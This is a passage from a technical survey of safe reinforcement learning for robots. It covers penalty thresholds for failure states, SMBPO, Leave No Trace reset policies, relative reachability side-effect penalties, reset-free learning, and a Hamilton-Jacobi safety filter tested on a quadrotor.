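Raising the penalty above the threshold does not reduce the optimal policy's return, because that policy never receives the penalty. Values inside the safe set stop changing, even as those outside it keep falling. Under intrinsic fear, however, good policies may have to pass through the penalised states and lose reward there.

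The threshold grows roughly in proportion to $e^{T_f/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time after which a reward counts for 37% of an immediate one. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses reward at a rate of 1 while it walks along the shelf, gains it at a rate of 1 while it falls, and receives nothing once it reaches the far end or the floor. Walking the whole shelf takes 5 time units. With $\tau=1$, the required penalty is about 4.4 for a fall that lasts 1 time unit, 13.7 for 2 units, and 39 for 3 units.

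A more far-sighted robot sometimes needs a larger penalty. As $\tau$ becomes very large, the threshold for the shortest fall rises again, towards 6, because walking to safety reduces the total reward by 5 and falling adds 1.

### Rewards that make failure attractive

The shelf robot needs a penalty because its rewards favour falling. Massiani and colleagues study the same problem in a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. They use $\gamma=0.6$ and try three reward functions:

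- If the satellite earns 1 only when it is at rest at the target distance, any positive penalty is enough.
- If it earns 1 whenever it is near the target distance, whatever its speed, the penalty must be 111. Some of the rewarded states are in the unsafe set, because the satellite is passing through too fast for its thruster to save it.
- If it loses 1 for moving fast and also pays for thrust, the penalty must be 136. Some safe states now have long runs of negative reward ahead of them, which can make a quick failure look better.

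They therefore advise designers to use positive rewards inside the safe set and negative ones outside it where they can, since these never raise the required penalty. If one doomed state leads to another, they advise penalising the earlier one because this shortens the delay. Designers seldom know the exact safe set, but a rough estimate is often enough to tell which rewards are harmless.

A designer could in theory skip this work by choosing an enormous penalty, but Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because very large ones can cause numerical trouble and poor exploration. *CSPO* (2026) also reports that large penalty coefficients can make learning noisier and the resulting policies too cautious.

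A penalty is also a poor way to set an acceptable level of risk. In another of their examples, the designer will tolerate a policy that takes a fatal but rewarding action up to 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the action from 0 to 1 is equally good, so the agent has no reason to settle on 10%.

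### Learning from imagined crashes

Neither analysis covers how an agent can find the optimal policy when it does not know the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues extend their result to an agent with a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states, which they assume always contains the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action has a value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest value is safe. Far from any recorded data, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold.

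Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), puts a looser version of this into practice:

1. The agent collects some initial data with random actions. It then runs an episode with its current policy and stores the transitions.
2. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the next state and reward from all the stored data.
3. The algorithm recalculates $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards so far.
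4. Starting from stored states, it uses the networks to simulate $H$ further steps.
5. The agent's Q-function and policy train on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated transitions. Every failure state has a fixed value of $-C/(1-\gamma)$.

The designer supplies a test that recognises failure in any real or simulated state. The agent can therefore learn from simulated crashes, which is not possible with intrinsic fear.

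The algorithm departs from the theorem by averaging over the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst one, because Thomas and colleagues found that the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. They also had to guess $H$, so they tried 5 and 10 and kept 10 because it worked slightly better. If a robot can stagger for 100 steps after failure becomes unavoidable, a penalty calculated for 10 steps is too small. A longer horizon would raise the penalty but also give prediction errors more time to build up.

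### Fewer falls in simulation

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed if they fell over. The robots earned reward for moving forward. The standard versions of three of these tasks also give a bonus for every step without a fall. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus so that the reward would not already encode safety.

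Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with MBPO, which is the same algorithm with $C=0$, and with a version of MBPO that kept the bonus. The other four baselines were Recovery RL, Lagrangian relaxation, SQRL and RCPO, which rely on learned failure predictors instead of a model of the dynamics. They ran each algorithm five times per robot. They plot the cumulative number of failures against reward but don't list the counts. SMBPO matched or beat the rewards of the four model-free methods with what they call "a fraction of the violations". MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but failed more often. In a separate test with hand-picked values of $C$, larger penalties led to substantially fewer failures but slower progress.

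*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) repeated part of the comparison on the same four robots. SMBPO again earned high rewards with few failures, while Lagrangian relaxation and RCPO earned much less even after many failures. The paper's method, which penalises predicted risk and needs no model of the dynamics, did better than SMBPO on the hopper and humanoid and slightly worse on the other two.

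The penalty does not account for all of SMBPO's advantage over model-free methods. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou et al., 2022) compared eight algorithms on a cart with a pole, a quadrotor and two navigation tasks. All three model-based methods, including MBPO, which ignores safety, had fewer failures during training than the model-free ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to model-based methods needing less real experience. Their own algorithm, which also replaces actions it predicts to be unsafe, had fewer training failures than SMBPO on every task.

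### Random outcomes and random actions

The penalty bound is harder to extend to environments with random outcomes. Thomas and colleagues sketch a version in which an action is unacceptable if it leads to eventual failure with probability at least $\delta$, however well the agent acts afterwards. They assume that every such action causes failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their bound on $C$ divides by $q\gamma^H-\delta$. But they note that $q$ cannot exceed $\delta$, so this divisor is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. With rewards between 0 and 1, no positive $C$ satisfies their original condition.

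Correcting the algebra would not solve the problem. If $\delta$ is 10%, an action with a 9.9% risk is acceptable and one with a 10% risk is not. No penalty can guarantee that the agent prefers the acceptable action, because a slightly higher reward for the other could outweigh the tiny difference in risk. The approach needs a gap between acceptable and unacceptable risks.

Random actions weaken the guarantee too. SMBPO builds on SAC, which gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty makes the optimal policy perfectly safe under such a bonus, because the policy gives every action some probability. A large enough penalty does make the most likely action safe, so after training a designer can have the agent always take that action. A larger bonus requires a larger penalty.

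The bonus also helps keep the agent away from the edge of the safe set, because it rewards the agent for keeping more actions available and fewer actions are safe near the edge. In simulations of a pendulum and a hopper, policies trained with a larger bonus withstood stronger random disturbances to their actions, though some of the hopper policies did so by standing still.

### While the agent is still learning

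Even in a deterministic world, the guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which the agent does not have when it starts learning. The derivation compares the true values of actions, but a learning agent has only estimates of them. A penalty of a million does not deter an agent from an action it wrongly expects to be harmless. SMBPO can reduce such mistakes only once its model is accurate enough to predict the crash, and it collects its first data by taking random actions.

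Longer training may not produce the promised policy either. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the value function, because changing values outside the safe set can then change values inside it. A penalty that once worked can also stop working because of forgetting, the problem that intrinsic fear was meant to solve.

*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) therefore uses the penalty only as a guide. Its analysis shows that if some policy meets the constraints and the penalty is large enough, some actions close to the optimal policy's choice meet the constraints and still make progress on the task. A planner that checks the constraints explicitly can search for those actions while the robot is moving.

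## Leave No Trace and states that cannot be undone

Intrinsic fear and failure penalties both require someone to specify which states are catastrophic, but *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) does not. Its agent learns to undo its actions as well as perform its task, and an action counts as unsafe if the agent probably could not undo it.

The idea also addressed a practical problem. After each attempt, a robot usually needs a person to put everything back in place, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset, and it learns nothing while it waits. Designers can prevent some breakages by forbidding dangerous actions, but the list of rules grows and the rules need exceptions. For instance, a robot should avoid hitting itself except when it is clapping.

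### Safety as the ability to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an earlier version of the criterion. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Most physical machines violate this assumption. For example, a model helicopter cannot fly back to its launch pad after a crash.

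Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require the agent to keep a way home. The agent leaves a home state $s_0$ and explores with a policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $T$ someone recalls it, perhaps because the helicopter is low on fuel, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

$$\Pr\big[\text{after exploring with }\pi_o\text{ until }T,\ \pi_r\text{ reaches }s_0\big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

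This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. A single return policy has to work across that uncertainty. If the agent knows that one of two paths leads home and the other is a trap, but cannot tell which is which, its chance of returning is 50%, even though a safe path exists.

Being able to return is a stricter condition than being in the safe set. If home is in the safe set, so is any state from which the agent can certainly get home without failing. The reverse doesn't hold, because the car trapped in the dead-end alley is in the safe set but cannot go home.

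Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that no fixed set of safe states or actions can capture this kind of safety. In their counterexample, a safe policy and a fatal one use the same action in the same state, but differ in how they continue and how often they take the risk. Suppose an icy ledge traps a rover on 1% of crossings. A policy that crosses once satisfies $\delta=0.98$, but one that crosses 100 times leaves the rover only a 37% chance of still being free. Marking the ledge as either safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of these policies.

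Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general algorithm for it. Moldovan and Abbeel instead enforce a stricter condition that they can compute. They average the possible dynamics and subtract a penalty wherever those dynamics disagree. Under these corrected dynamics, the agent first finds the best policy for returning, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the stricter condition. The resulting policy is guaranteed to be safe if the agent's beliefs are sound, but it may explore less than it safely could.

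The test used a simulated rover and height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and never get out. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon trapped the rover in one. Over 15,000 steps, that algorithm reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the height map by 3,214 units. The safe version reduced it by 7,680 units at $\delta=0.98$ and 35,975 at $\delta=0.70$. A version that used the average dynamics without the penalty performed as badly as the ordinary algorithm, even with $\delta=0.98$.

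The crater doesn't damage the rover, so a designer who listed only crashes would have missed it. But the algorithm had to replan over the whole map after every step, which took about 6 seconds for 5,000 squares at $\delta=0.98$. Replanning this way is impractical for a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds are continuous.

### Forward and reset policies

Eysenbach and colleagues replace this planning with two learned policies. The forward policy receives the usual task reward, while the reset policy receives a high reward in states that resemble the start of an episode, such as standing upright at the starting point. The two take turns controlling the robot, and each can learn from the other's experience.

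Before the forward policy's action takes effect, the algorithm checks $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the reset policy's Q-value for that action. A low value means that the reset policy would probably struggle to get back. If the value is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the algorithm cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. This is an early abort. The forward policy can therefore use only the state-action pairs in

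$$\mathcal E^*=\{(s,a):\ Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min}\}.$$

A state is allowed if it has at least one such action. The allowed set grows during training as the reset policy gets better at returning, which gives the agent more places to explore.

The threshold is easiest to interpret if the agent receives a reward of 1 once it has reset and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is then the probability that the agent resets successfully, and $Q_{\min}=0.4$ requires a probability of at least 40%. With discounting, the value also depends on how long the reset takes. If $\gamma=0.99$, a certain reset that takes 50 steps has a value of about 0.61, the same as an immediate reset with a 61% chance of success.

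In most of the Leave No Trace robot simulations, the reset reward ranged from 0 to 1 at each step, so a Q-value could approach 100. The default threshold was 10. If an agent received no reward until it was back at its starting state and 1 per step from then on, its Q-value would pass this threshold even if getting back took 229 steps. With a threshold of 80, getting back could take at most 22 steps.

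The algorithm checks each action separately, so it does not limit the total risk. An action that traps the agent one time in twenty, but is otherwise easy to undo, passes a threshold of 0.9 every time. The total risk therefore grows as the agent repeats the action, as it does on the icy ledge.

### Uncertain Q-values

Early aborts depend on Q-values for states that the agent may never have visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an ensemble, usually of 20 Q-networks with different random starting weights, whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. They compare three rules:

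- Optimistic: abort only if every network's value is below $Q_{\min}$.
- Realist: abort if the average is below it.
- Pessimistic: abort if any network's value is below it.

In a gridworld, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. Caution about the unknown generally causes this problem, because an agent that never enters an unfamiliar state cannot learn that it is harmless. In the robot simulations, the choice of rule made little difference, and having several networks mattered more. With a single network, the agent failed to learn a task in which an arm pushes a puck to a goal, and still needed many hard resets. Adding more networks to the ensemble slightly reduced the number of hard resets.

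### Deciding that a state is irreversible

Leave No Trace requests a hard reset after $N$ failed attempts by the reset policy, because proving that no policy could recover a stuck agent is generally too hard. Every irreversible state eventually triggers a hard reset, but a reversible state can too if the reset policy is still poor. A larger $N$ causes fewer unnecessary hard resets but leaves a trapped agent stuck for longer.

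Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, tried a similar rule on a cheap robot arm. One policy put a cube in a tray and another took it out, so each reset the scene for the other. In some sessions, the robot called a person after two failures in a row. In others, it kept trying as long as the cube was within reach. The retry limit saved no robot time over 51 minutes of practice. Attempts to put the cube in the tray succeeded about as often directly after a failure (8 of 13) as they did overall (28 of 47).

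With a failure rate of about 40%, two failures in a row would happen about 16% of the time even if nothing was wrong, so they are weak evidence that a state is irreversible. The sample is small, and Telrandhe and Sharma do not rule out a moderate tendency for failures to cluster.

### How many hard resets it saved

In the gridworld, some squares trapped the agent until it received a hard reset. Raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

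Eysenbach and colleagues then compared their method with standard training on simulated robots. These included a pusher, which could knock its puck out of reach, and the "cliff cheetah", a running robot that could fall off a 14-metre cliff.

| Task | Hard resets compared with standard training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | About half | The same, though learning was somewhat slower |
| Cliff cheetah | About a tenth | Substantially higher |

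These results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because standard training includes a hard reset after every episode, even if nothing went wrong. Learning to reset would therefore avoid many hard resets even in an environment without any danger. Varying the threshold is more informative because the rest of the method stays the same. On the pusher task, raising $Q_{\min}$ to 80 reduced hard resets by 33% with nearly the same reward, so the early aborts did prevent some irreversible mistakes.

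In a separate test on the pusher, allowing one reset attempt led to 64% fewer hard resets than standard training. Allowing four attempts cut the remaining hard resets by a factor of 2.5 but reduced the reward by up to a quarter. Hard resets fall partly because an agent that spends time on four failed attempts has less time to get stuck again. On the cliff cheetah, extra attempts brought hard resets down to nearly zero without changing the reward.

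A learned reset can also help where nothing is irreversible. In one task, the agent had to swing a ball into a cup. An agent that never reset failed to learn to catch a ball hanging below the cup. If it caught the ball, it received the maximum reward by keeping it in the cup, so it got little further practice. The reset policy dropped the ball again, which gave the forward policy another attempt.

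All these experiments took place in simulation, where a hard reset takes no effort and the program can read the exact state. A real robot would have to estimate from noisy sensor readings whether it had returned to its starting state.

### What the designer still specifies

Leave No Trace removes the need to list catastrophes, but the designer must instead define a reset reward and a set of states $\mathcal S_{\text{reset}}$ that count as successful resets. For the cliff cheetah, the reset reward depended on the robot's distance from the starting point, whether it was standing, and how much effort it used. For the robots with rewards scaled between 0 and 1, any state with a reset reward above 0.7 counted as a successful reset.

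Describing one normal state is often easier than listing everything that could go wrong, but anything the description leaves out is unprotected. The pusher's reset reward depends on the puck's position and the arm's movement. If the arm scratches the table during the reset, the reset still counts as a success even though the scratch remains.

The designer also has to choose a task that the agent can return from. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can reset from at least one of the states with the highest task reward. Otherwise, finishing the task could require a hard reset.

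Like intrinsic fear, Leave No Trace cannot prevent the first accident, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Later methods reduce this problem by training recovery policies on recorded violations.

### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

Some tasks require irreversible actions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state forbids this task.

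One gridworld in Eysenbach and colleagues' Leave No Trace comes close to this problem. It has two equally good goals, one of which traps the agent. The reset policy keeps the agent away from the trap, and the agent loses nothing because it can reach the other goal. If the trap were the only goal, the reset policy would prevent the agent from doing its task.

An agent can cause harm and still return to its starting state. A car that injures a cyclist may still be able to drive home, and if the reset reward measures only the car's position and condition, the reset counts as a complete success. The agent also has to avoid failure on the way back, and checking this requires a defined set of failure states, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

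Reversibility also does not measure how serious an irreversible event is. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all hard resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach. They suggest giving each type of reset its own penalty, which would again require a person to decide how bad each outcome is.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues try to measure how much an action limits the states an agent can reach later. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead of forbidding actions, so the agent can still do something irreversible if the reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

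They first define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\mathbb E\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get there. If $\gamma_r=1$, this is the probability of ever reaching $y$ under the best policy. A smaller $\gamma_r$ gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states:

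$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta\,d_{RR}$, where the designer chooses $\beta$.

In the Box gridworld, an agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can never be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes it against a wall, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to that state is therefore equally large for both routes, and the agent took the shorter one. With a relative reachability penalty, it took the longer one, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

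The measure still handles large amounts of damage poorly. Suppose a room contains ten vases, which the agent can break but not repair, and $\gamma_r=1$. Breaking one vase rules out half of all arrangements of intact and broken vases, for a penalty of 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The total penalty for breaking all ten is only about twice the penalty for breaking one, so it does little to deter an agent that has already broken several from breaking the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which could correct this if the weights were right.

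The choice of baseline causes problems too. In another gridworld, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. Using a world where the agent never acted as the baseline avoids this interference but can create another bad incentive. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back and let it break, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

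It isn't always clear what doing nothing means. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. That makes the baseline a catastrophe, and Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent compared with this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment, even ordinary movements can greatly change the future. A strong penalty would then stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one might fail to prevent real damage.

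Some lost options matter more than others. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Krakovna said that a useful measure of impact probably cannot be independent of human values. In her example, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the loss might be serious if it is some special kind. Counting reachable states cannot distinguish these cases without information about what people care about.

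The exact calculation is also impractical outside small gridworlds. It compares every pair of states, and the experiments relied on a perfect simulator to work out the baseline.

### Reset-free learning in 2026

Recent work applies learning without regular resets to vision-language-action models. These are large neural networks, trained mostly on human demonstrations, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on simulated tasks such as putting an object on a plate. Scheduled resets came only once every 32 tasks, and between them objects gradually scattered until some were out of reach. The robot then received no reward to learn from.

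Learned resets in the style of Leave No Trace did no better than the scheduled resets alone. Wu and colleagues explain that putting objects back was as hard to learn as the original tasks, and that the robot could still lose an object while practising. A short script that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or left the robot's workspace raised the success rate from 14% to 64%. The script also did best when every method was limited to 1,000 resets, so its advantage did not come from resetting more often.

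This result is stronger evidence against learned resets than against early aborts, because the training procedure that Wu and colleagues describe does not include early aborts. The script also relies on exact object positions from the simulator. But the result suggests that where a person can easily describe an unrecoverable state, specifying it may work better than waiting for the agent to discover it.

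In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid learning a general reset because, they argue, a robot that could restore any scene might already have most of the skills it is supposed to learn. Their system instead uses a vision-language model to choose a task that is possible in the current scene, favouring tasks the robot often fails. Its eight tasks form reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer.

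On a real robot arm, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. One six-hour run included 456 attempts and required 30 human interventions. In only two of these was an object outside the robot's reach. In the other 28, objects lay in awkward positions or were hard to separate, and the robot lacked the skill to continue. A more capable robot could have reversed many of these states. Whether a state is irreversible therefore depends on the agent as well as the world, and can change as the agent learns.

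Code can also perform resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues had AI coding agents write programs that reset the scene and check whether an attempt succeeded. After people gave feedback on these programs, the agents improved the robots' policies without further human help, reaching 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight tries allowed per attempt. The system also sets hard limits on where and how the robot may move. Crossing one ends the attempt as a failure and triggers a reset, so the limits define an explicit failure set.

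## A quadrotor that computes its unsafe region

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017; journal version 2019), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues calculate the unsafe set instead of having the robot learn it from accidents. They tested the method on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, as it learned to fly up and down in a room. The designer required its altitude to stay between the floor (0 m) and the ceiling (2.8 m). A computer then derived the unsafe set from an approximate model of the vehicle and a bound on the model's error.

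Earlier learning robots relied on a human pilot who could take over, an empty test track or a safety net. Fisac and colleagues wanted a safety filter that could replace these precautions, work with any learning algorithm and interfere as little as possible.

### From the margin to the safety function

The margin function $g(s)$ expresses the altitude limits as one number per state. For the quadrotor, it can be the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer:

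$$g(s)=\min(h,\ 2.8-h),$$

where $h$ is the altitude in metres. The margin ignores speed. At 0.7 m it is 0.7, whether the quadrotor is hovering or falling fast.

The safety function $V(s)$ is the lowest margin the quadrotor will ever reach from state $s$ under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The disturbance $d$ stands for everything the model leaves out, such as air currents and small differences between vehicles.

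Fisac and colleagues treat this as a game. The controller tries to keep the lowest margin high, while an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance to make it low:

$$V(s)=\max_{\text{controller}}\ \min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \inf_{t\ge 0}\,g(s_t).$$

The opponent can react to the controller's actions but must choose disturbances within a bound $D(s)$. Real air currents are not chosen to defeat the controller, but a controller that can handle the worst disturbance within the bound can handle all the others too.

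The states with $V(s)\ge 0$ form the robust safe set, from which the controller can keep the quadrotor within its limits under any disturbance within the allowed bound.

### How ignorance enlarges the unsafe set

Suppose the quadrotor is falling at 2 m/s, and full thrust can decelerate it at 4 m/s² after overcoming gravity. It then needs $2^2/(2\times4)=0.5$ m to stop. If an unmodelled force might pull it down at up to 1.5 m/s², the controller can rely on only 2.5 m/s² of deceleration, and the stopping distance rises to 0.8 m.

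| Altitude while falling at 2 m/s | Margin $g$ | $V$ if the model is exact | $V$ if it may be wrong by 1.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 m | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 m | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

At 0.7 m, the quadrotor is in the safe set if the model is exact, but in the unsafe set if the model's acceleration may be off by up to 1.5 m/s². The vehicle and the floor are the same in both cases, so the unsafe set depends on the designer's knowledge as well as on physics. If the error bound were above 4 m/s², the safe set would be empty, because the worst disturbance could force the quadrotor to the floor from any altitude.

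The ceiling requires less room. If the controller cuts the motors, gravity slows the climb at 9.8 m/s². Even with an upward acceleration of 1.5 m/s² opposing gravity, a quadrotor climbing at 2 m/s stops within about 0.24 m.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition

When no simple stopping formula exists, a computer can find $V$ by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition. Under this condition, the value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the value a moment later if the controller picks the best action and the opponent picks the disturbance that is worst for the controller.

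The quadrotor at 1.2 m in the table has $V=0.4$ under the wider bound. If it brakes at full thrust against the worst disturbance, its margin shrinks but $V$ stays at 0.4. It stops at 0.4 m, where the margin equals $V$.

Inside the safe set, the condition is

$$0=\min\Big\{g(s)-V(s),\ \ \max_a\min_{d\in D(s)}\nabla V(s)\cdot f(s,a,d)\Big\}.$$

Here $f$ is the rate at which the state changes, so the second term is the rate at which $V$ changes. Either the current margin is the lowest, or the best action keeps $V$ constant against the worst disturbance.

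The calculation, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, starts with $V=g$ on a grid of states and works backwards in time. It lowers $V$ wherever the opponent can force a smaller margin later, and ends when the values in the safe set stop changing. Fisac and colleagues stored the result in a table so that the flight software could look up $V$ and the safe action almost instantly.

### When the filter takes over

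The filter lets the learning algorithm choose any action while $V(s)>0$. Once $V$ reaches zero, the filter applies the action that raises $V$ fastest against the worst disturbance. Fisac and colleagues call this rule least-restrictive because it does not limit the learner inside the safe set. In the example with a bound of 1.5 m/s², the learner may let the quadrotor fall at 2 m/s until it is 0.8 m above the floor, when the filter applies full thrust.

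Early aborts in Leave No Trace work similarly, but the agent must first learn which actions it can undo. The quadrotor's filter has $V$ before the first flight, so it can prevent even the first crash if the model and the disturbance bound are right.

The bound on the disturbance does not have to be right everywhere. States with the same value of $V$ form contours, as on a map. Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe controller can keep the quadrotor from crossing any contour with $V\ge0$ along which the disturbance stays within its bound, so one such contour between the quadrotor and the floor is enough. A quadrotor with a higher $V$ has more contours left along which the bound might hold, which is a reason to intervene early when the model looks unreliable.

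### Learning the disturbance

A wide disturbance bound leaves the learner only a small safe region, but forces that occur in flight may exceed a bound that is too narrow. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate the disturbance during the flight. They measure the quadrotor's acceleration and subtract the model's prediction. The difference measures the disturbance at that altitude and speed.

A Gaussian process then estimates the disturbance in states the quadrotor has not visited. This statistical method assumes that similar states have similar disturbances. It gives each state a mean estimate $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, which is small near past measurements and large far from them. The new bound is the 95% interval

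$$D(s)=[\mu(s)-1.96\,\sigma(s),\ \mu(s)+1.96\,\sigma(s)].$$

The computer uses this bound to solve the game again and obtain a new safe set. The 95% applies to each state separately, so the bound is less likely to hold at all states at once.

Recomputing the safe set took about two seconds in the experiments, which is too slow if the model becomes inaccurate when the quadrotor is just above the floor. The system therefore also runs a faster check, which uses the latest measurements to update the probability $\lambda(s)$ that the disturbance in the current state lies within the bound. If $\lambda$ falls below a threshold the designer chose, the filter takes over, even if $V$ is well above zero.

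Suppose the original estimate of the disturbance was 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², which gives a 95% bound of ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the estimate to 0.8 m/s² and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability that the disturbance lies within the old bound drops from 95% to about 64%. The filter can react to this drop before any measurement crosses the bound.

The check gives a weaker guarantee than the contour theorem because it covers only the current state. With probability at least $\lambda$, the safe action will keep $V$ from falling at that moment. Checking a whole contour would give a guarantee for the entire flight, but the available numerical methods could efficiently handle only about 25 points at once.

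### Three flights

In the first flight, the quadrotor had to alternate between altitudes of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The learning algorithm adjusted the weights of a simple flight controller. Fisac and colleagues set all these weights to zero and started the quadrotor in mid-air, so it immediately went into free fall. When it reached the edge of the safe set, computed with a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s², the filter applied full thrust and the quadrotor came to a hover just above the floor.

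For a while, control switched rapidly between the filter and the learner. After about 40 seconds, the learner managed to climb towards its target, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the planned path. The filter then intervened only during the steep descents. The quadrotor never crashed, although its initial controller could not fly it.

The second flight tested revising the safe set during flight. The quadrotor started with hand-tuned weights and the same ±1.5 m/s² bound. After 10 seconds, the Gaussian process produced a new bound from the little data it had. This bound was inaccurate near the floor, so the resulting safe set was too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the new bound, and the confidence check repeatedly kept the quadrotor from descending. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first. The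 quadrotor then resumed its low passes, and the confidence check did not interrupt it again.

Fisac and colleagues note that the whole flight stayed inside the last safe set they computed, including the part flown before they computed it. That set is also an estimate, but the result shows that the system can recover from an overconfident estimate.

For the third flight, they used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s², wide enough to cover the model's usual errors. After 45 seconds, they switched on a fan. It stood on the ground and pointed slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. The onboard controller used some of its power to stay level in the wind, and the model did not include the resulting disturbance to the vertical motion.

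Without the confidence check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, the filter detected the mismatch near the floor and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. The safe set did not change in either case, because Fisac and colleagues had switched off the recomputation.

Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014) reported a similar result with an earlier version of the system in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They deliberately gave a quadrotor a disturbance bound ten times narrower than in their previous test. The quadrotor hit the ground twice with the standard filter. With a check on the model, it retreated to the part of the state space with the highest $V$ and stayed there until the system had computed a better model.

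These comparisons cover only a few flights, so they don't give a crash rate. The fan test also suited the confidence check, because the disturbance grew gradually towards the floor and the quadrotor could measure it on the way down. The theory assumes that neighbouring states have similar disturbances. A sudden gust just above the floor could leave the quadrotor no time to react.

### What the method needs to know

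The calculation covered only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, while a separate onboard controller kept the quadrotor level. With 100 values per variable, two variables require 10,000 grid points and six require a trillion. A full description of a quadrotor's position, orientation and motion has twelve variables, which would require $10^{24}$ points.

Leaving variables out makes the model less accurate. Akametalu and colleagues had included rotor speed as a third variable, because the rotors respond to a command with a time constant of 0.15 seconds. A quadrotor falling at 2 m/s drops 0.3 m in that time. In the two-variable model, the disturbance bound has to cover this delay as well as the other effects the model omits.

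The method also needs approximate dynamics from the start. Fisac and colleagues obtained them by placing each quadrotor on a scale and measuring how much the reading dropped at different thrust commands. During the flights, a motion-capture system tracked the vehicle with cameras around the room and supplied its state. A robot outdoors would have to estimate its own position and speed, and errors in those estimates could place it on the wrong side of the boundary.

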